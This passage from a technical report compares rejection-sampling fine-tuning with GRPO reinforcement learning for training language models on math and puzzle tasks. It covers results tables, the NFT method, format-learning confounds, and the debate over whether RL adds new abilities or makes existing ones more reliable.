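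The experiments used three simplified methods that sample from the current model throughout training. The first trains only on correct answers, the second only lowers the probability of wrong answers, and the third does both with equal weights. The test tasks were GSM8K and Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target.

| Training | GSM8K, Qwen2.5-0.5B | Countdown, Qwen2.5-0.5B | GSM8K, Qwen2.5-1.5B | Countdown, Qwen2.5-1.5B |
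|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 55.9 | 37.7 | 78.2 | 71.4 |
| Correct answers only | 51.7 | 44.0 | 75.0 | 53.6 |
| Wrong answers only | 55.3 | 0.0 | 76.0 | 0.0 |
| Both | 55.7 | 37.9 | 76.4 | 65.9 |

Fine-tuning on both correct and wrong answers came close to GRPO in three of the four columns, and also on GSM8K with models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. But it lowers the probability of wrong answers, so it is not rejection-sampling fine-tuning. The fair comparison for this report is between GRPO and fine-tuning on correct answers only, which scored 17.9 points lower than GRPO on Countdown with the larger model and 6.3 points higher with the smaller one.

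Learning from failures was not enough for the two models that scored zero. Both solved almost no Countdown problems at the start, and making wrong answers less likely didn't lead them to right ones. Some models also started below 1% on GSM8K, including DeepSeekMath-7B-Instruct, which had already been trained for mathematics and reached 82.4% with GRPO. That model was almost certainly failing on answer format, so the GSM8K gains partly measure how quickly a model learns to format its answer.

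Samineni and colleagues also found that wrong answers grew much longer under GRPO, but not under training on correct answers only. They attribute this to GRPO dividing an answer's penalty by its length, so that a longer wrong answer receives a smaller penalty per token.

### Making use of wrong answers

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *NFT*, kept the SFT objective and added wrong answers to it. Their starting point is that the old policy is a mixture of its correct and wrong answers:

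$$\pi_{\text{old}} = r\,\pi^+ + (1-r)\,\pi^-,$$

where $r$ is the success rate on the prompt, $\pi^+$ is the old policy restricted to correct answers and $\pi^-$ is the old policy restricted to wrong ones. If the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, stands in for $\pi^+$, the implied distribution of wrong answers is

$$\pi_\theta^- = \frac{\pi_{\text{old}} - r\,\pi_\theta}{1-r}.$$

Ordinary maximum-likelihood training of $\pi_\theta^-$ on the wrong answers then makes them less likely under $\pi_\theta$. Suppose $r = 0.25$ and a wrong answer had a probability of 0.04 under the old policy. Lowering its probability under $\pi_\theta$ from 0.04 to 0 raises its probability under $\pi_\theta^-$ from 0.04 to about 0.053, which is its share of the old policy's wrong answers.

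With a suitable weight for each prompt, the method has the same gradient as GRPO when the samples come from the current policy. Chen and colleagues tested it on Qwen models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. They report that it clearly beat online rejection-sampling fine-tuning and matched or beat GRPO, and they attribute most of the usual gap between rejection sampling and reinforcement learning to discarding wrong answers. They also prove that, with unlimited data and model capacity, training on wrong answers alone leads to $\pi^+$, which is also rejection sampling's target. The advantage of keeping wrong answers must therefore come from learning faster or more accurately with limited data.

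*Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites evidence that near misses are much more informative than random errors, and proposes training a separate model to write plausible wrong solutions. That difference may help explain why Xiong and colleagues gained so little from treating all wrong answers alike.

### One experiment with the same prompts and verifier

In *Is It RL or Data?*, Chaudhry (2026) asked whether rejection-sampling fine-tuning could match GRPO given the same data. The experiment used Qwen3-4B-Base and a synthetic counting task in which every answer is one integer. In one easy problem, the model must take the integers from 7 to 32, keep the multiples of 7, multiply each by 3, reduce it modulo 7, subtract 9 and give the most common result, which is −9.

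Chaudhry sampled eight answers to each problem from the base model. A problem was easy if at least six were correct, medium if two to five were, and hard if no more than one was. These labels defined three training sets:

- 100 easy prompts
- 100 mixed prompts, about a third from each level
- 73 curated prompts, the mixed ones with between one and seven correct answers out of eight

For rejection-sampling fine-tuning, the base model generated 192 answers per prompt in a single round, and Chaudhry trained on every distinct correct one. GRPO ran for 300 steps, each using eight new answers to each of eight prompts. Both methods had 19,200 answers for the easy and mixed sets, but for the curated set rejection sampling had 14,016 while GRPO had 19,200. Chaudhry trained LoRA adapters in both cases, with three random seeds per condition.

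Chaudhry tuned only the weaker method. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning got a search over 27 runs, while GRPO used one recipe from earlier work.

The first results column below gives accuracy on 300 test problems when the model always takes the most probable next token. The second gives average accuracy over eight sampled answers. Pass@64 covers only 100 of the test problems.

| Training | Greedy answer | Sampled answer | Pass@64 |
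|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3 | 42.5 | 98.0 |
| Rejection sampling, easy prompts | 65.9 | 53.5 | 94.0 |
| Rejection sampling, mixed prompts | 69.6 | 54.4 | 96.3 |
| Rejection sampling, curated prompts | 66.9 | 51.2 | 95.3 |
| Three rounds of rejection sampling, curated prompts | 70.1 | 58.5 | 96.7 |
| GRPO, easy prompts | 74.3 | 70.1 | 95.7 |
| GRPO, mixed prompts | 78.8 | 77.1 | 96.3 |
| GRPO, curated prompts | 77.8 | 76.3 | 96.7 |
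| GRPO, reward only for answer format | 63.7 | 60.3 | 94.0 |
| GRPO, random reward | 47.7 | 33.6 | 91.0 |

On the curated prompts, GRPO's greedy accuracy averaged 10.9 points higher, with gaps of 12.0, 10.3 and 10.3 points across the three pairs of seeds. With equal numbers of samples, GRPO led by 8.4 points on easy prompts and 9.2 on mixed ones, so the extra samples on the curated set probably don't explain its lead there.

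Most of GRPO's improvement came on the 100 hard test problems. The base model solved 29.0% of them, and the three single-round rejection-sampling conditions averaged between 23.3% and 29.7%. GRPO reached 40.7% with easy prompts, 52.7% with curated ones and 58.0% with mixed ones.

The training data makes this result less surprising. Hard prompts were 34% of the mixed set but supplied only 595 of the 7,961 answers that rejection sampling kept, or 7%. Chaudhry set no limit on the number of answers per prompt. GRPO sampled eight answers each time it used a prompt and gave rare successes a large weight.

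Chaudhry had predicted that the curated set would let rejection sampling recover most of GRPO's advantage, but rejection sampling scored 2.7 points lower with the curated set than with the mixed set. Curating made no detectable difference to GRPO, which already skips uninformative prompts. The share of prompts in the mixed set with eight equal rewards rose from 26–29% early in the run to 61–70% at the end.

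Sampling from the improving model helped more. Three rounds, each starting from the previous adapter, recovered 3.2 of the 10.9 points, or about 30%. The other 70% could come from learning from failures, refreshing the sampling model 300 times instead of three, GRPO's higher learning rate, or its additional samples. The 30% is uncertain because the three-round version took more gradient steps, and evaluating the same model on another machine could shift its test accuracy by up to 2.3 points.

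### What the controls reveal

Training with a random reward lowered greedy accuracy by almost 20 points, so GRPO's gain depended on the verifier. Rewarding only the answer format also lowered greedy accuracy, but it raised sampled accuracy from 42.5% to 60.3%, more than any version of rejection sampling did. The sampled gains from rejection-sampling fine-tuning may therefore come almost entirely from better answer formatting.

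On GSM8K, the base model scored 88.0%, the single-round rejection-sampling models about 91% to 92%, and the GRPO models about 93%. A model trained with a format-only reward also reached 93.2%, so this is another case where the gains may come from learning the format.

A single round of rejection sampling barely changed greedy accuracy, so GRPO's lead over it is about the same size as GRPO's gain over the untrained model. In many other experiments in this report, one round produced a clear gain. A cap on easy answers or more frequent resampling might have made rejection sampling a stronger baseline, and Chaudhry says the result applies only to this recipe and budget.

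Training with GRPO also produced longer answers, and any answer that reached 4,352 tokens was cut off and counted as wrong. On the test set, GRPO would still lead by at least 6.0 points if every cut-off rejection-sampling answer were counted as right and every cut-off GRPO answer as wrong. On a harder set with longer problems, between 20% and 55% of GRPO's answers were cut off, and Chaudhry draws no conclusion from that set. The length penalty that Samineni and colleagues blame for long answers can't be the whole cause, because Chaudhry's GRPO loss didn't divide by each answer's length.

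The experiment also covers only one synthetic task and one model. Each control has one seed, and the rejection-sampling seeds for a given prompt set all used the same answers. Chaudhry registered the curated comparison before training, but added the three-round version and the comparisons on easy and mixed prompts after seeing the test results.

### Why the studies disagree

How often rejection sampling draws new samples seems to explain much of how close it comes to full reinforcement learning. Xiong and colleagues refreshed RAFT's samples in every iteration, and RAFT++ nearly matched GRPO. In Chaudhry's experiments, rejection sampling fell far behind reinforcement learning when it drew samples only once, and drawing them three times closed part of the gap. A direct test would use Chaudhry's 100 prompts and refresh the samples at every step, training both with and without wrong answers.

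Frequency can't explain everything, though, because Havrilla and colleagues' expert iteration needed only two rounds to beat PPO. It had thousands of training questions and far more samples than PPO, while Chaudhry's had at most 100 prompts and an equal or smaller budget. With so few prompts, a model trained for several epochs on one batch can quickly run out of things to learn from it.

The comparisons also differed in which reinforcement learning algorithm they used and how well it was tuned. PPO lost to RAFT++ in both of Xiong and colleagues' comparisons, while GRPO narrowly beat RAFT++. DeepSeek's tests suggest that some of rejection sampling's older wins may have been over badly tuned PPO. Chaudhry tuned only rejection sampling, which makes its loss harder to dismiss, but tuning the learning rate can't compensate for a dataset with hardly any hard problems.

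The results also depend on the task. In Samineni and colleagues' experiments, most of the methods finished within a few points of one another on GSM8K. The gaps were larger on Countdown, and they went in opposite directions for the two sizes of Qwen model. A benchmark on which every method does well may hide differences that appear when correct answers are rare.

### New abilities or more reliable ones

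Researchers also dispute whether RL teaches a model to solve new problems or makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. Yue and colleagues (2025) raised the question in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* Chaudhry summarizes them as arguing that RL with a verifier sharpens the base model's distribution without expanding it.

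Pass@k is the usual test of whether RL enables a model to solve new problems. If RL raises pass@1 but not pass@k at a large $k$, it has probably made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve. Chaudhry's GRPO models fit this pattern. Their sampled accuracy rose by 28 to 35 points, but their pass@64 was slightly below the base model's 98.0%. Because the base model could already solve nearly all the problems, this test could hardly have detected an expansion in what the model could solve.

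Havrilla and colleagues' 7B model had more room to improve in coverage, but their results also suggest that the gains were mainly in reliability. The model's pass@96 was 76% after two epochs of SFT and 72% after four. PPO raised the two-epoch model to 80%, so about half of its apparent gain in coverage over the four-epoch model came from avoiding overtraining.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025), a reply to Yue and colleagues, questions what pass@k measures and scores the reasoning separately from the final answer. When $k$ is large, a model can often pass by guessing. A model with a 5% chance of guessing an answer on each attempt has a 96% chance of getting it at least once in 64 attempts. Many of Chaudhry's problems have small integers as answers, so the base model's 98% probably includes some correct answers with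 faulty reasoning. If RL replaces lucky guesses with sound solutions, pass@64 may not change even though the model's reasoning has improved.

The dispute also affects the choice between RL and rejection sampling. Chaudhry reports that *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025) tested the two halves of the RL signal separately. Reinforcing only correct answers raised pass@1 but lowered pass@k at larger $k$, while penalizing only wrong answers often matched GRPO. The lower pass@k is consistent with the fast drop in entropy that Xiong and colleagues saw in RAFT++. The failures on Countdown show that penalties alone aren't enough when the model produces almost no correct answers.

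Davis and Recht point out that both methods need the model to find a correct answer at least occasionally. Full RL can still learn from correct answers that one round of rejection sampling misses, because an answer too rare to appear in the first batch may become common enough to appear after the policy improves.

### From small models to production

The gradient derivation holds for a model of any size, and so does the arithmetic explaining why a dataset fills with easy answers. Developers of large models therefore have good reason to cap the number of answers per prompt, refresh the samples often and check that the answers stay varied. The size of GRPO's lead is much less likely to carry over to large models. Chaudhry's entire project used 253 GPU-hours, compared with about 41,000 for training DeepSeek-R1, and the largest models in these comparisons have 32 billion parameters.

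Nearly all the evidence also comes from mathematics and puzzles with exact verifiers. It is a weak guide to writing or general conversation, where Apple found rejection sampling more effective and where a reward model's errors affect both methods. Production models generate much longer reasoning, so each sample takes more compute, which changes how much compute discarding wrong ones wastes.

Most of these experiments use rejection sampling instead of RL, whereas many pipelines since 2024 use it to prepare a model for RL or to combine models already trained with RL. DeepSeek-R1's stage scores and Apple's MintAct runs give more direct evidence about those uses. A method that scores ten points below GRPO on its own could still work well for transferring GRPO's gains to another model.
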